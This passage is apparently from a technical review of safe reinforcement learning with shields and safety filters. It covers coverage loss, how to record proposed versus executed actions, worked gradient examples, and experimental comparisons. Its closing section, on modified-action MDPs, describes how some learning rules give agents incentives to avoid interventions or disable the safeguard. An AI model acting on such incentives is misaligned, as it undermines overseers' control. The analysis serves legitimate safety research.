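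In the corridor, the bound is tight for the late safeguard and loose for the early one. We set $\gamma = 0.9$, count an agent that has fallen or arrived as staying where it is, and take the mean under the unsafeguarded agent's distribution. For the late safeguard, the bound and the true distance are both 0.42, because a walk that the safeguard saves never rejoins one that ended at the foot of the cliff. For the early safeguard, the bound is 0.93 but the true distance is 0.51, because many of the agents it turns back at square 2 would have come back from square 1 by themselves.

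Earlier versions of the bound used the largest $D_{TV}$ in any state instead of the mean. Those versions would be useless for a safeguard, because a single state in which the safeguard always overrules the agent would make the largest value 1, however rarely the agent went there. The remaining weakness is the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Because of it, Achiam and colleagues' theoretically guaranteed update would have taken very small steps at high discount factors, so in practice they limited the size of each update directly.

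The bound is much too pessimistic for the many real systems that recover quickly from a disturbance, such as a hovering drone that drifts back to its set point. *ACPO* (2023), which deals with average reward and no discounting, instead relates the two distances through the eigenvalues of the transition matrix. These roughly measure how quickly a system's past state stops affecting its current one. This approach requires the trainer to know something about the dynamics, whereas the discounted bound requires only the rate.

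### States without data

With the early safeguard, the agent never sees square 1, but its value function still returns a number for it. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 and falling is worth −1, with no discounting. Without a safeguard, the random agent's true values for squares 1 to 4 are −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. With either safeguard, the agent always reaches the goal, so every square it visits has a value of 1.

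A table keeps its starting number for square 1, as it did for the untried turn into the stairwell. A function approximator instead calculates a number from the squares it was trained on. A straight line fitted to squares 2, 3 and 4 gives 1 for both square 1 and the foot of the cliff. A neural network's estimate is less predictable and might be too high or too low, but nothing in the data can correct it. Training longer under the same safeguard improves the fit only where it was already good.

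Krasowski and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Packer and co-workers in which trained agents struggled in states outside their training distribution. The same problem can arise when a policy learns without a safeguard and then works with one, the reverse of the usual order. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Intervention-Robust VLA* with a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model learned from human demonstrations, and a filter based on a control barrier function then kept the arm from hitting obstacles that blocked its usual path. The filter pushed the arm into positions that no demonstration had included, where the model's actions became unreliable.

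Huang and colleagues replaced some of the repeated demonstrations with ones that completed the task along curved or offset paths, without any obstacles present. With the same filter and no additional data, the share of trials that were both safe and successful rose from 0 to as much as 90 per cent. They also prove that adding demonstrations brings the training data closer to the filtered robot's states, if the added demonstrations are closer to those states than the ordinary ones. The result depends mostly on this condition, which nobody can check in advance because the filtered robot's states depend on the finished policy. The study used imitation learning, so it shows a policy failing where it lacks data, but not how a learned value function goes wrong there.

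Data collected under a safeguard also lack the penalty for harm, here the −1 for falling, and this can help learning as well as hurt it. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) compared agents in a grid where some squares could be covered with lava. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 10, while stepping into lava gave −1,000 and ended the episode. PPO without a safeguard received the penalty repeatedly and, in most of its five runs, learned not to move. A second version stored each fatal state and action in a table the first time it occurred and blocked that action in that state from then on. It was the only method in the comparison that found the best policy.

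Shperberg and colleagues conjecture that the PPO agent stopped moving because it kept repeating the same heavily penalised mistakes. Their approach requires the agent to recognise which action was fatal, and they gave it this information directly. The approach also allows each mistake once, whereas a shield computed from a model allows none. Such a shield contains the information about the lava, which the policy may never learn.

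### More steps, and sometimes more reward

An agent that is kept from falling misses that experience but gets longer episodes, which help most when reward is rare. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tested shields on six small grid tasks in which the agent cannot see its exact state. In a maze with traps, an agent choosing at random lasted about 12 steps before crashing. With a shield it couldn't crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps on average. Unshielded random runs ended with a highly negative reward 95 per cent of the time, so a learner without a shield would need at least about 240 steps for each visit to the exit.

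Carr and colleagues explain the advantage of their shields with a problem that has three regions. The first is a dead end, the second always leads to the goal, and the third leads to the goal with a small risk of disaster. An agent that enters regions at random learns about the second one in only a third of its episodes. The shields block both disasters and dead ends, so every episode goes to the second region. The agents learn faster, but their data contain nothing about the other two regions. When Carr and colleagues switched off the shield abruptly, the agents then violated the safety rule.

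Longer episodes don't always mean more reward per step. In the corridor, an agent without a safeguard reaches the goal once every 10 steps. The early safeguard improves this to once every 8 steps, but the late one worsens it to once every 12, because the agent keeps wandering near the cliff. A trainer who compares methods by episode could conclude that the late safeguard speeds up learning, since it raises the share of successful episodes from 60 to 100 per cent. In simulation, where restarting takes almost no time or effort, the per-step figure matters more.

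Some shields change little. In another of the six tasks, the agent has to get past a faster robot to reach an escape door. A random agent reached the door about 1 per cent of the time without the shield and 8 per cent with it, and the shield improved learning only marginally. Carr and colleagues found that the shield often blocked no actions, and that many of the actions it did block were very unlikely to cause a collision.

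Shielding had mixed results on a modified version of MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) reports 30 training runs of 4,000 steps for each combination of learning rule and shielding. With DQN, the shield raised the number of runs without any unsafe step from 9 to 30, and the number that reached the goal at least once from 23 to 28. The improvement in safety is clear, but the five extra runs that reached the goal could be chance. With Sarsa, slightly fewer runs reached the goal with the shield, which the paper attributes to the shield's caution.

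### Maps of visited states

Two papers recorded which states their agents visited. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) places a simulated ant in an environment with 400 states, a predator in the middle and a goal on the far side. The closer the ant gets to the predator, the more likely it is to slip towards it. The paper counts visits to each state over 10,000 episodes for an unshielded agent, one with a shield computed from the true slip probabilities, and three with shields that used probabilities estimated during training.

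The unshielded agent and the agent whose shield used the true probabilities explored fairly freely around their routes. Two of the estimated shields used cautious intervals around each probability, and their ants reached the goal along a few narrow paths. The third used a single best estimate for each probability, and its ant almost never left the area around the start. All of these agents used ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.05, and their random picks could include actions that the shield would block, so occasional random steps were not enough to ensure wide exploration of the map.

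The problem feeds on itself. A shield that learns from the agent's data can't tell a dangerous action from one that nobody has tried. States along the first workable route collect data and come to look safe, while the rest continue to look risky, so the shield holds the agent to that route. Brorholt and colleagues found that in an aircraft task this could even make the more cautious shields less safe, because the first route was imperfect and a safer one may have remained unexplored. When they made the random actions obey the shield too, the agent stopped trying new actions once the shield allowed one route, and in two of the five tasks it missed better ones. (Ways of reaching new states safely are a separate problem.)

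Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, found a more severe case in a maze with lava. They tested an existing filter that learns from related mazes which actions tend to be bad. In each state, 95 per cent of the time, it rejects every action whose learned value is below the average for that state. Unless all the values are equal, at least one action is below average, so the filter rejects actions even where there is no danger. The agent stayed near its starting square and never earned any reward. The filter had learned from the maze used for the map, among others, so unfamiliar surroundings don't explain the failure.

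Doan and colleagues then added a check on the state. The filter kept the same rule for rejecting actions but applied it only where the agent's view resembled views stored from dangerous places. With this change, the agent visited every state and reached the goal. It entered lava much less often than an agent without a filter, but more often than one with the original filter.

Both papers present their results as heat maps and give no number for coverage. The ant's map comes from a single run of each method, and the maze experiments used three random seeds. These results show that an over-cautious safeguard can confine an agent almost completely, but not how often this happens.

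### Resets after an intervention

In the corridor calculation, the episode continues after an intervention. Some trainers instead end the episode and return the agent to the start. With the late safeguard, this produces 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 1.2 visits, the same as with no safeguard, because an intervention ends the walk where a fall would have. The share of time on square 1 returns to 13 per cent, and only 60 per cent of episodes reach the goal.

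A backup controller may also carry the agent somewhere safer before handing back control. If it takes the agent from square 1 to square 4, the expected visits to squares 1 to 4 are 1, 2, 3 and 2, not counting visits made while the backup controller is in control. The agent spends 25 per cent of its time next to the goal, compared with 17 per cent when the safeguard turns it back at square 1. The same safety rule and trigger therefore give three different sets of training data, depending on what the safeguard does next.

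Research on starting states, conducted without safeguards, suggests that differences in which states an agent sees affect what it learns. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained PPO agents to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Some always started at the beginning, while others sometimes started at a later stage, for example with the key already in hand. In tests from the normal start, training with mixed starts improved success and return in 11 of 12 comparisons. Varying only the door and the key's position at the moment of decision improved success in seven of the 12, so the benefit depends on which starting states training adds.

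A trainer can deliberately choose the states from which the agent starts. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a safety filter by restarting near states where the filter failed but could still have prevented the failure. The method favours states on high-reward paths, since excessive caution would do the most damage there. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) chooses starting states partly by how long episodes from them last, which it uses as a readily available estimate of their safety. That estimate would be misleading with a working safeguard, because dangerous states would no longer end episodes early. The time until the first intervention would be a natural substitute. Both methods require putting the system into a chosen state, which is easy in simulation but often impossible with a real machine.

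### Checks to run

The most useful check requires a simulator. The trainer saves a copy of the policy, runs it for the same number of episodes with the safeguard on and off, and counts the visits to each state, or to each cell of a coarse grid if the states are continuous. Half the L1 distance between the two sets of visit frequencies is the share of the agent's time that has shifted to different states. Two runs with identical settings also differ by chance, so the trainer repeats the run with the safeguard on and uses the distance between those two runs as a baseline.

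The list of states that appear only with the safeguard off is more useful than the total, because it shows where the agent will have to guess. The trainer should count state-action pairs as well, since a check on squares alone would miss the pairs that the corridor's late safeguard removes. If the agent never enters a state in 300 independent episodes, the trainer can be 95 per cent confident only that it enters that state in fewer than about one episode in a hundred. The counts go out of date as the policy changes, so the trainer should repeat the check during training. If the simulator and the shield come from the same model, both counts will omit any hazard missing from that model.

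The second check is to map the intervention rate in each state, which is the number of interventions divided by the number of visits. In the corridor with the late safeguard, the overall rate is 8.3 per cent, but the map shows 50 per cent on square 1 and zero everywhere else. A cluster like this marks the edge of the states in the data, and the missing states lie just beyond it. Frequent interventions where there is no apparent hazard suggest a filter like the one in the lava maze.

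If an expert's behaviour is available, the map can also show whether interventions fall where they could teach something. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) considers an overseer who reacts only to the state and intervenes in state $s$ with probability $\varphi(s)$. It proves that the interventions push the learner towards the expert in proportion to

$$\sum_s \varphi(s)\,\big[\rho^{\text{learner}}(s) - \rho^{\text{expert}}(s)\big]$$

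where $\rho$ is how often each of them visits the state. Interventions in states that the learner visits often and the expert avoids count towards the sum, and those in states that both visit equally add nothing.

A trainer without a simulator can't make the first comparison but can still draw the map, as long as the training log records each refused action and the state in which the agent proposed it.

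## Deciding which action and reward to store

After an intervention, the log contains the action the agent proposed and the action taken instead, but only one reward and one next state. The trainer has to decide which action to store with that outcome, and whether to lower the reward because the agent proposed something unsafe. These choices determine which problem the agent learns to solve. With some learning rules, a bad choice teaches the agent to propose the actions that the safeguard blocks.

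### Four kinds of record

Krasowski and colleagues set out four options. In all of them, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ are those the environment returned after the executed action $\tilde a$. The options differ only when an intervention has occurred.

| Option | What the trainer stores after an intervention | The problem these records fit |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | $(s, a, r, s')$ | The task with the safeguard built into it |
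| Proposed action with penalty | $(s, a, r - p, s')$ | The same task, with a charge $p$ for every refused proposal |
| Executed action | $(s, \tilde a, r, s')$ | The original task, restricted to permitted actions |
| Both | The penalised record and the executed-action record | The original task for permitted actions, the charged one for refused actions |

"The task with the safeguard built into it" has a precise form. Let $\pi_r(\tilde a|s)$ be the probability that the safeguard substitutes $\tilde a$ in state $s$. Proposed-action records then follow the transition function

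$$T_\varphi(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} T(s,a,s') & \text{if } \varphi(s,a) = 1 \\ \sum_{\tilde a} \pi_r(\tilde a|s)\, T(s,\tilde a,s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the reward function changes in the same way. In this altered problem, turning right beside the stairwell is just another way of going ahead. That is accurate for as long as the safeguard stays in place. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, assume that it does stay, because they want the best performance from a drone and its filter together. A trainer with that aim has good reason to learn the altered problem.

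The penalty is the trainer's own addition, so the agent no longer maximises exactly what the task rewards. It can be a constant or, under projection, grow with the distance between the two actions. (How large to make it depends on whether the safeguard will later come off.)

Both records can be stored without much contradiction because permitted actions have the same rewards and transitions in the altered problem as in the original. The executed-action record is therefore an extra sample of an action the agent might have chosen itself.

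With discrete masking, the agent executes the action it samples, so there is only one action to store. Masking by rescaling changes almost every proposed action, so the stored action could be either the proposed one or the executed one. Krasowski and colleagues store the proposed action when rescaling, because the executed one would give the learner inconsistent data.

An executed action can't be stored if it isn't one the agent can choose. This happens when the agent chooses between a few fixed forces and the backup controller applies a force between two of them. Krasowski and colleagues left this combination out of their experiments for that reason. When a backup controller keeps control for several steps, storing executed actions produces one ordinary record per step, but a proposed-action record has to cover the whole takeover. If the controller acts for three steps at a reward of −1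 each and $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward to store with the proposed action is $-1 - 0.9 - 0.81 = -2.71$, and the learning rule must multiply the value of the state after the takeover by $0.9^3 = 0.729$ instead of 0.9.

Earlier researchers mostly stored proposed actions. Of the 20 earlier general-purpose methods that Krasowski and colleagues tabulate, eight store the proposed action without a penalty, six store it with a penalty, and two store the executed action. The other four use a special algorithm, do not learn under the safeguard, or have no entry in the table.

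### One state, worked through

An example with a single state can show how the options differ for an on-policy learner. The agent picks one of three actions, and the episode ends. Action A gives a reward of 1, action B gives a reward of 2, and action C is unsafe, so the safeguard always replaces it with B. The current policy picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

The policy is a softmax, which gives each action $k$ a score $z_k$ and sets $\pi_k$ to $e^{z_k}$ divided by the sum over all actions. Differentiating the logarithm gives

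$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_a}{\partial z_k} = \mathbf{1}[a = k] - \pi_k$$

where the first term is 1 if $k$ is the action in the record and 0 otherwise. REINFORCE multiplies this by the reward. If the action in the record really came from the policy, the average change in each score, leaving out the learning rate, is

$$\sum_a \pi_a r_a\,(\mathbf{1}[a=k] - \pi_k) = \pi_k\,(r_k - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_a \pi_a r_a$$

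An action's score rises if it pays more than the policy's average.

With proposed-action records, C appears to pay 2. The average is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 2 = 1.8$, and the changes for A, B and C are

$$0.2\,(1 - 1.8) = -0.16, \qquad 0.2\,(2 - 1.8) = 0.04, \qquad 0.6\,(2 - 1.8) = 0.12$$

The agent learns to propose the unsafe action, C, more often. C gains three times as much as B because the policy proposes it three times as often, even though B earned the reward in both cases. With a learning rate of 1, one average update raises the probability of C from 0.60 to 0.64. The estimate is correct, since C really is as good as B while the safeguard is in place.

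A penalty of 0.5 lowers both C's reward and the average reward to 1.5. The changes for A, B and C become −0.1, 0.1 and 0. C does not change in the first update, then starts to decline as B raises the average above 1.5. With a penalty of 0.4, C would still gain slightly at first.

With executed-action records the formula above no longer applies, because the actions in the records don't have the policy's probabilities. A occurs with probability 0.2, B with 0.8 and C never. Writing $q$ for these probabilities, the average change is

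$$\sum_a q_a r_a\,(\mathbf{1}[a=k] - \pi_k) = q_k r_k - \pi_k \sum_a q_a r_a$$

The sum at the end is again 1.8, so A changes by $0.2 - 0.36 = -0.16$, B by $1.6 - 0.36 = 1.24$ and C by $0 - 1.08 = -1.08$. This looks like the best result so far, since the agent moves quickly away from the unsafe action and towards the best safe one.

### Why a constant must not matter

Subtracting 3 from every reward makes A's reward −2 and B's −1, so B is still better than A by 1. The two options that store only the proposed action give the same updates as before, but the executed-action update reverses direction.

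| Option | Change in A, B, C | The same with every reward 3 lower |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.16, 0.04, 0.12 | −0.16, 0.04, 0.12 |
| Proposed action, penalty 0.5 | −0.10, 0.10, 0 | −0.10, 0.10, 0 |
| Executed action | −0.16, 1.24, −1.08 | −0.16, −0.56, 0.72 |
| Both | −0.34, 1.06, −0.72 | 0.02, −0.38, 0.36 |

In a one-step task, adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises the expected reward of every policy by $c$. The slope of expected reward therefore stays the same, and an unbiased estimate of that slope must stay the same on average too. With actions drawn from the policy it does, because the constant contributes

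$$c \sum_a \pi_a\,(\mathbf{1}[a=k] - \pi_k) = c\,(\pi_k - \pi_k) = 0$$

With executed actions, the constant instead contributes $c\,(q_k - \pi_k)$, which here is $c$ times (0, 0.6, −0.6). For $c = -3$ that is (0, −1.8, 1.8), exactly the difference between the two columns. The strong push away from C in the first column therefore came mostly from the rewards all happening to be positive. Any positive reward raises the executed action relative to the others, and any negative reward lowers it. Since C is never executed, it rises whenever the rewards are negative.

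Subtracting a critic's estimate $V$ from each reward hides this bias without removing it. If $V$ equals the true mean of 1.8, the executed-action update is −0.16, 0.16 and 0, which seems harmless. If $V$ is too high by $e$, the update gains $e \times (0, -0.6, 0.6)$, which pushes the agent towards C. A new critic usually outputs values near zero, which are too high in every state when a task has negative rewards. If $V$ is too low, the error pushes the agent away from C. If the actions were drawn from the policy, the same error would have no effect on the average update.

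PPO multiplies each update by the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. This ratio doesn't correct for the intervention, because both probabilities come from the agent's own policy. For action B, the ratio starts at 0.2/0.2 = 1, although B took effect with probability 0.8.

The size of the bias depends on how far the safeguard moves the action. For a Gaussian policy with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1, the slope of $\log \pi(\tilde a)$ with respect to the mean is $\tilde a - \mu$. The robot that proposed sideways speeds around 0.5 had a mean executed speed of 0.33 under projection and 0.09 under random replacement. A constant reward of 1 should not shift the policy's mean, but here it would shift it by −0.17 per update under projection and −0.41 under random replacement.

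### Weights cannot recover a refused action

Importance weighting, the usual correction for off-policy data, works for A and B. A occurred as often as the policy picks it, so its weight is 1. B's weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which removes the extra credit B received when it replaced C.

C would need a weight of 0.6/0, but no record contains C as an executed action, so there is nothing to weight. The weighted update is therefore missing a term equal to 0.6 times the reward C would actually have given. The update is 0.08, 0.28 and −0.36, which is correct only if that reward is exactly 0. Lowering every reward by 3 changes the update to −0.28, −0.08 and 0.36, so it still depends on the constant added to the rewards. Neither update would change if executing C actually gave a reward of −100.

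On-policy learning can still use the executed action correctly if the trainer changes the probability instead of the weight. The agent and safeguard together execute B with probability $\pi_B + \pi_C$. If the learning rule uses the slope of $\log(\pi_B + \pi_C)$ whenever B is executed, the average update is −0.16, 0.04 and 0.12, the same as for proposed-action records. The updates are less noisy because, when B is executed, they don't depend on whether the agent chose B or C. The calculation requires the safeguard's substitution probabilities, and continuous projection complicates it by concentrating probability on the boundary of the safe set.

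Masking gives a third correct update. The masked policy picks A and B with probability 0.5 each, and the average score changes are −0.25, 0.25 and 0, whatever constant the trainer adds. The learning rule must also use the masked probabilities. If the code samples from the masked policy but computes the slope from the unmasked one, the average changes are 0.2, 0.7 and −0.9, so the score of A rises even though A is the worse of the two safe actions.

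According to Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, when a filter changes an action after the agent has chosen it, an on-policy algorithm must store the proposed action, while an off-policy algorithm may store either the proposed or the executed action. If it stores the executed action, it learns from the filter as it would from an expert.

### Q-learning from executed actions

Q-learning is off-policy, so it avoids the bias described above. In the three-action state, its estimates converge to 1 for A and 2 for B, however often the safeguard intervenes. Subtracting 3 from every reward lowers both estimates by 3 and preserves their order.

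C's estimate stays at its starting value. If the table starts at 0, the agent soon prefers B and proposes C only in its random moves, or one step in thirty with ε = 0.1 and three actions. If the table starts at 5, the estimates for A and B fall towards their true values while C's stays at 5. From then on, the agent proposes C at every greedy step, and the safeguard replaces it every time.

This doesn't reduce the agent's reward in this example, because the safeguard happens to substitute the best action. If the safeguard substituted A instead, the agent would collect 1 per step when it could have 2. Random moves would bring its estimate for B to 2, but it would still prefer the action it estimates at 5. Starting the estimates at 0 doesn't prevent this problem when rewards are negative, as the stairwell example showed.

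The trainer can correct the agent's choice of action in two ways. One is masking, which lets the agent choose only among permitted actions. The other is to store both records, giving C its own record with a penalty. This brings C's estimate to $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$, below B's.

The starting value can also distort the values of other states through the update target. Suppose an earlier state leads to this one with a reward of 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The earlier state's correct value is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. If the maximum in the target includes C at 5, the estimate becomes 4.5, and the state before that one gets 4.05. Replacement and projection therefore also need the rule that masking uses, a maximum over permitted actions only, when the trainer stores executed actions. Proposed-action records need no such change, as Gros and co-workers showed in 2020, because they include records of C, and C's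 value is correct for the altered problem.

For discrete actions, the rule adds little computation because the trainer can store the list of permitted actions in $s'$ with the record. Off-policy actor-critic methods such as TD3 have no such list. They build the target from the action that the current actor would take in $s'$, so the safeguard has to check that action, and correct it if necessary, every time the algorithm replays the record. Krasowski and colleagues ran TD3 on the drone task with two gradient steps per environment step and 512 records in each gradient step. With those settings, the safeguard would make 1,024 additional checks per environment step, while acting safely takes only one. A trainer with a slow safeguard may prefer proposed-action records for this reason alone.

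The actor has a similar problem. Training shifts it towards the actions with the highest value estimates from the critic, and if the critic was trained only on permitted actions, its estimate for a refused action can be almost anything.

### What happened in the experiments

In the comparison already described, Krasowski and colleagues trained agents with all four kinds of record. On the drone task, averaged over the five algorithms, the penalised record gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions during training, under both random replacement and projection. Its reward was also higher than the average for agents without a safeguard. The training curves leave the penalty out of the reward, so they measure only performance on the task. A constant penalty was enough to produce these results. Storing the executed action, alone or in addition to the penalised record, appeared to improve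 results under projection and worsen them under replacement.

The trained agents' final results are more specific. The table reports them using the same measures as the earlier table for the drone task: mean reward (nearer zero is better) and intervention rate. Its first column repeats results from that table.

| | Proposed | Proposed with penalty | Executed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous PPO, random replacement | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.36 (41%) |
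| Continuous PPO, projection | −0.31 (47%) | −0.33 (44%) | −0.44 (68%) | −0.39 (57%) |
| Discrete PPO, random replacement | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.38 (32%) |
| Discrete PPO, projection | −0.34 (46%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.44 (74%) | −0.35 (16%) |
| TD3, random replacement | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.21 (6%) |
| TD3, projection | −0.25 (26%) | −0.22 (26%) | −0.21 (28%) | −0.21 (28%) |
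| SAC, random replacement | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.16 (5%) |
| SAC, projection | −0.20 (52%) | −0.19 (49%) | −0.19 (49%) | −0.20 (49%) |

The learning rule matters far more here than the type of safeguard. Storing executed actions gave the worst result in all four PPO rows, including the two with projection, but did not hurt TD3 or SAC. Averaged over the four algorithms in the table, it lowered the final reward under projection too, from −0.28 to −0.32, even though it improved the averaged training curves for projection.

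With random replacement, the PPO agents that learned from executed actions ended up having more than four in five of their proposed actions refused, so most of the actions the drone executed were random substitutes. Drift towards C would produce this pattern, and the bias points towards C when rewards are negative, as all the mean rewards in the results are. This explanation is still a conjecture, because Krasowski and colleagues did not test it and their printed formula for the drone's reward gives positive numbers, so it is uncertain whether the agents trained on negative rewards.

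Their explanation is that replacement moves the action further than projection does, which makes the executed action less likely under the agent's policy. The calculation with sideways speeds is consistent with this, but the pendulum results are not. On the pendulum, continuous PPO with projection scored −1.14 with executed-action records and had 76 per cent of its actions corrected, but it scored −0.06 with proposed-action records and needed no corrections. With random replacement, executed-action records lowered the score only to −0.13. Because the score fell most under projection, which moves actions least, distance can't be the whole explanation.

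The penalty's advantage also depends on the algorithm. With discrete PPO, the penalty cut interventions from 46 to 2 per cent under projection and from 41 to 1 per cent under a backup controller, where it also raised the reward from −0.34 to −0.19. For TD3 and SAC, most differences between the four options are small enough to be due to chance. On the pendulum, a penalty rarely made any difference because nearly every agent solved the task anyway.

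Alshiekh and colleagues made a different choice five years earlier. Their agents always update the executed action with the reward it earned. The refused action gets either a fixed punishment or the same reward as the executed action, depending on which of two rules is used. Under the punishment rule, the agent learns that an action is unsafe without ever taking it, but the final policy may still include such actions. Under the shared-reward rule, the best policy may well include refused actions, which does no harm as long as the shield keeps replacing them. With either rule, they say, the shield has to stay on after training.

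Their grid tests gave mixed results for the penalty. In a 9 by 9 grid with walls and bombs, an agent that ranked three actions and received a penalty for each refused one reached the maximum reward and learned faster than an agent without a shield. In the larger grid described earlier, the agent without penalties did best. Alshiekh and colleagues do not explain the difference. These agents used tabular Q-learning, which the extra records do not bias, so the results don't apply to PPO.

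For PPO, theory and experiments agree that the trainer should store the proposed action, and a penalty on the reward is the first thing to try. Krasowski and colleagues recommend storing the proposed action with a penalised reward wherever possible, and storing the executed action only for off-policy methods. They add that a penalty may need careful tuning on other tasks, or may fail if the agent finds a way to exploit it. For off-policy methods, the differences in performance are small, so the choice can also depend on how long the data will remain usable.

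### When the safeguard changes

An executed-action record pairs the action taken with what the environment did next, so it remains true if the trainer tightens, loosens or removes the safeguard. The outcome in a proposed-action record depends on which substitute the safeguard chose at the time, which is why Alshiekh and colleagues' convergence result requires a fixed substitution rule.

Suppose a new version of the safeguard replaces C with A instead of B. Proposing C now earns a reward of 1, but the old records pair C with a reward of 2. If half of the records for C in the replay buffer are old, the agent's estimate for C settles at 1.5, which is wrong for both versions. If the trainer removes the safeguard, all of these records are wrong, because C now takes the robot down the stairs. The executed-action records are still accurate, but they don't warn the agent either, because they leave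 out C. Penalised records at least give C a lower reward than B, if the penalty is large enough.

Replay buffers can keep old records for a long time. In the drone experiments, DQN's buffer could hold 1,000,000 records and SAC's 500,000, but training lasted only 200,000 steps, so neither algorithm discarded any. This was harmless because the safeguard stayed the same. PPO collected a new batch every 512 steps and used no older data. If the safeguard had changed, at most one of PPO's batches would have contained wrong records, although its critic would have needed longer to adjust.

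A trainer who expects to change the safeguard can store executed actions and calculate the values of refused ones when they are needed. In the altered problem, proposing a refused action is worth the average value of its possible substitutes:

$$Q_\varphi(s,a) = \sum_{\tilde a} \pi_r(\tilde a|s)\, Q_\varphi(s,\tilde a)$$

For C, this gives B's value of 2 under the old safeguard and A's value of 1 under the new one, without any new steps in the environment. The values on the right must also come from targets that apply the new safeguard, so the trainer has to recompute any stored lists of permitted actions and train on the old records again. This works for off-policy learning with a known safeguard, but not when a person takes over the controls, because there is no such formula for what the person will do.

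The log should store the proposed and executed actions separately, along with the task reward before any penalty, the version of the safeguard, and the probability the policy assigned to the proposed action, so that the trainer can later build any of the four kinds of record. A log with only the proposed action is not enough if the safeguard picked its substitute at random, because the trainer cannot tell which action earned the reward.

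## Predicting whether the agent ignores the safeguard or adapts to it

The learning rule and the stored action together determine whether the trained policy ignores its safeguard or adapts to it. Some rules produce a policy that acts as if every action it proposes will take effect, while others produce one that plans around the interventions, for example by avoiding places where they happen or disabling the mechanism that causes them. A single term in the rule is often enough for a trainer to predict which kind of policy will result.

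### The modified-action MDP

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, model the problem by adding one function to an ordinary MDP. In their modified-action MDP, $P_A(a|\pi,s)$ is the probability that action $a$ takes effect in state $s$ when the agent has policy $\pi$. They call $\pi$ the virtual policy. The distribution of executed actions is the empirical policy:

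$$\dot\pi(a|s) = P_A(a|\pi,s)$$

Without a safeguard the two policies are the same. Under masking, the empirical policy is the renormalised $\pi_m$ from earlier.

The function takes the whole policy as an input, not just the action proposed in $s$. It can therefore describe a supervisor who tests the policy elsewhere before letting it act, or one who inspects a neural network's activations. It also covers changes that nobody intends as a safeguard, such as worn motors, exploration noise, or the errors that result when engineers compress a network to fit small hardware.

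In an ordinary MDP, three definitions of the best policy agree. The best policy has the highest expected return, chooses the highest-valued action according to the Bellman optimality equation (which Q-learning solves), and chooses the highest-valued action according to its own value function (which is what Sarsa aims for). Once a safeguard changes some of the actions, these definitions can give different policies.

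### What each rule puts into its target

Suppose the agent takes a step with a reward of −1 and reaches a square where it currently values "go" at 10 and "stop" at 2. Its policy picks "go" there with probability 0.9, and an overseer changes half of those picks to "stop". With $\gamma = 0.9$, the rules produce the following average targets for the step just taken.

| Rule | Target | With the overseer | Without |
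|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ | 8 | 8 |
| Virtual Sarsa | $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, with $a'$ sampled from $\pi$ | 7.28 | 7.28 |
| Empirical Sarsa | $r + \gamma Q(s',\tilde a')$, with $\tilde a'$ the next executed action | 4.04 | 7.28 |
| Evolution strategies | None: the algorithm scores a whole policy by its total reward | – | – |

In the first three rows, the target updates the estimate for the action that took effect, so these are executed-action records.

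Evolution strategies try variations of a policy and keep those with higher returns. They use only the policy and its return, which already includes any effect of the interventions on reward, so they look for the policy that gets the highest return with the safeguard active.

Q-learning behaves differently because $P_A$ does not appear in its equation. The reward and the next state depend only on the action that took effect, and the maximum covers every action, including those the safeguard would not permit. The equation is the same as for the same environment without a safeguard, so it has the same solution, $Q^*$.

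Virtual Sarsa samples a next action from the policy but uses it only to calculate the update target. As exploration fades, the policy almost always picks the highest-valued action, so the target approaches Q-learning's. Langlois and Everitt prove that both rules converge to $Q^*$. Virtual Sarsa ignores the safeguard even though it learns on-policy, which corrects an earlier guess. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) had attributed the difference between algorithms to whether they learn off-policy or on-policy.

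Empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa. Its estimate $Q(s,a)$ correctly predicts the return if $a$ takes effect now and the safeguard keeps operating afterwards. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, so it accounts for later interventions but ignores the chance that the safeguard may intervene on the action it is about to take.

Langlois and Everitt use these results to distinguish two incentives. An adversarial state incentive leads the agent towards states where interventions constrain it less. An adversarial policy incentive leads it to adjust its policy so that the safeguard doesn't react. Reward maximisation creates both, Empirical Sarsa creates only the state incentive, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa create neither. The word "adversarial" also covers some harmless behaviour. An agent that avoids a cliff because a safeguard would slow it down there has a state incentive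 in the same formal sense as one that disables the safeguard.

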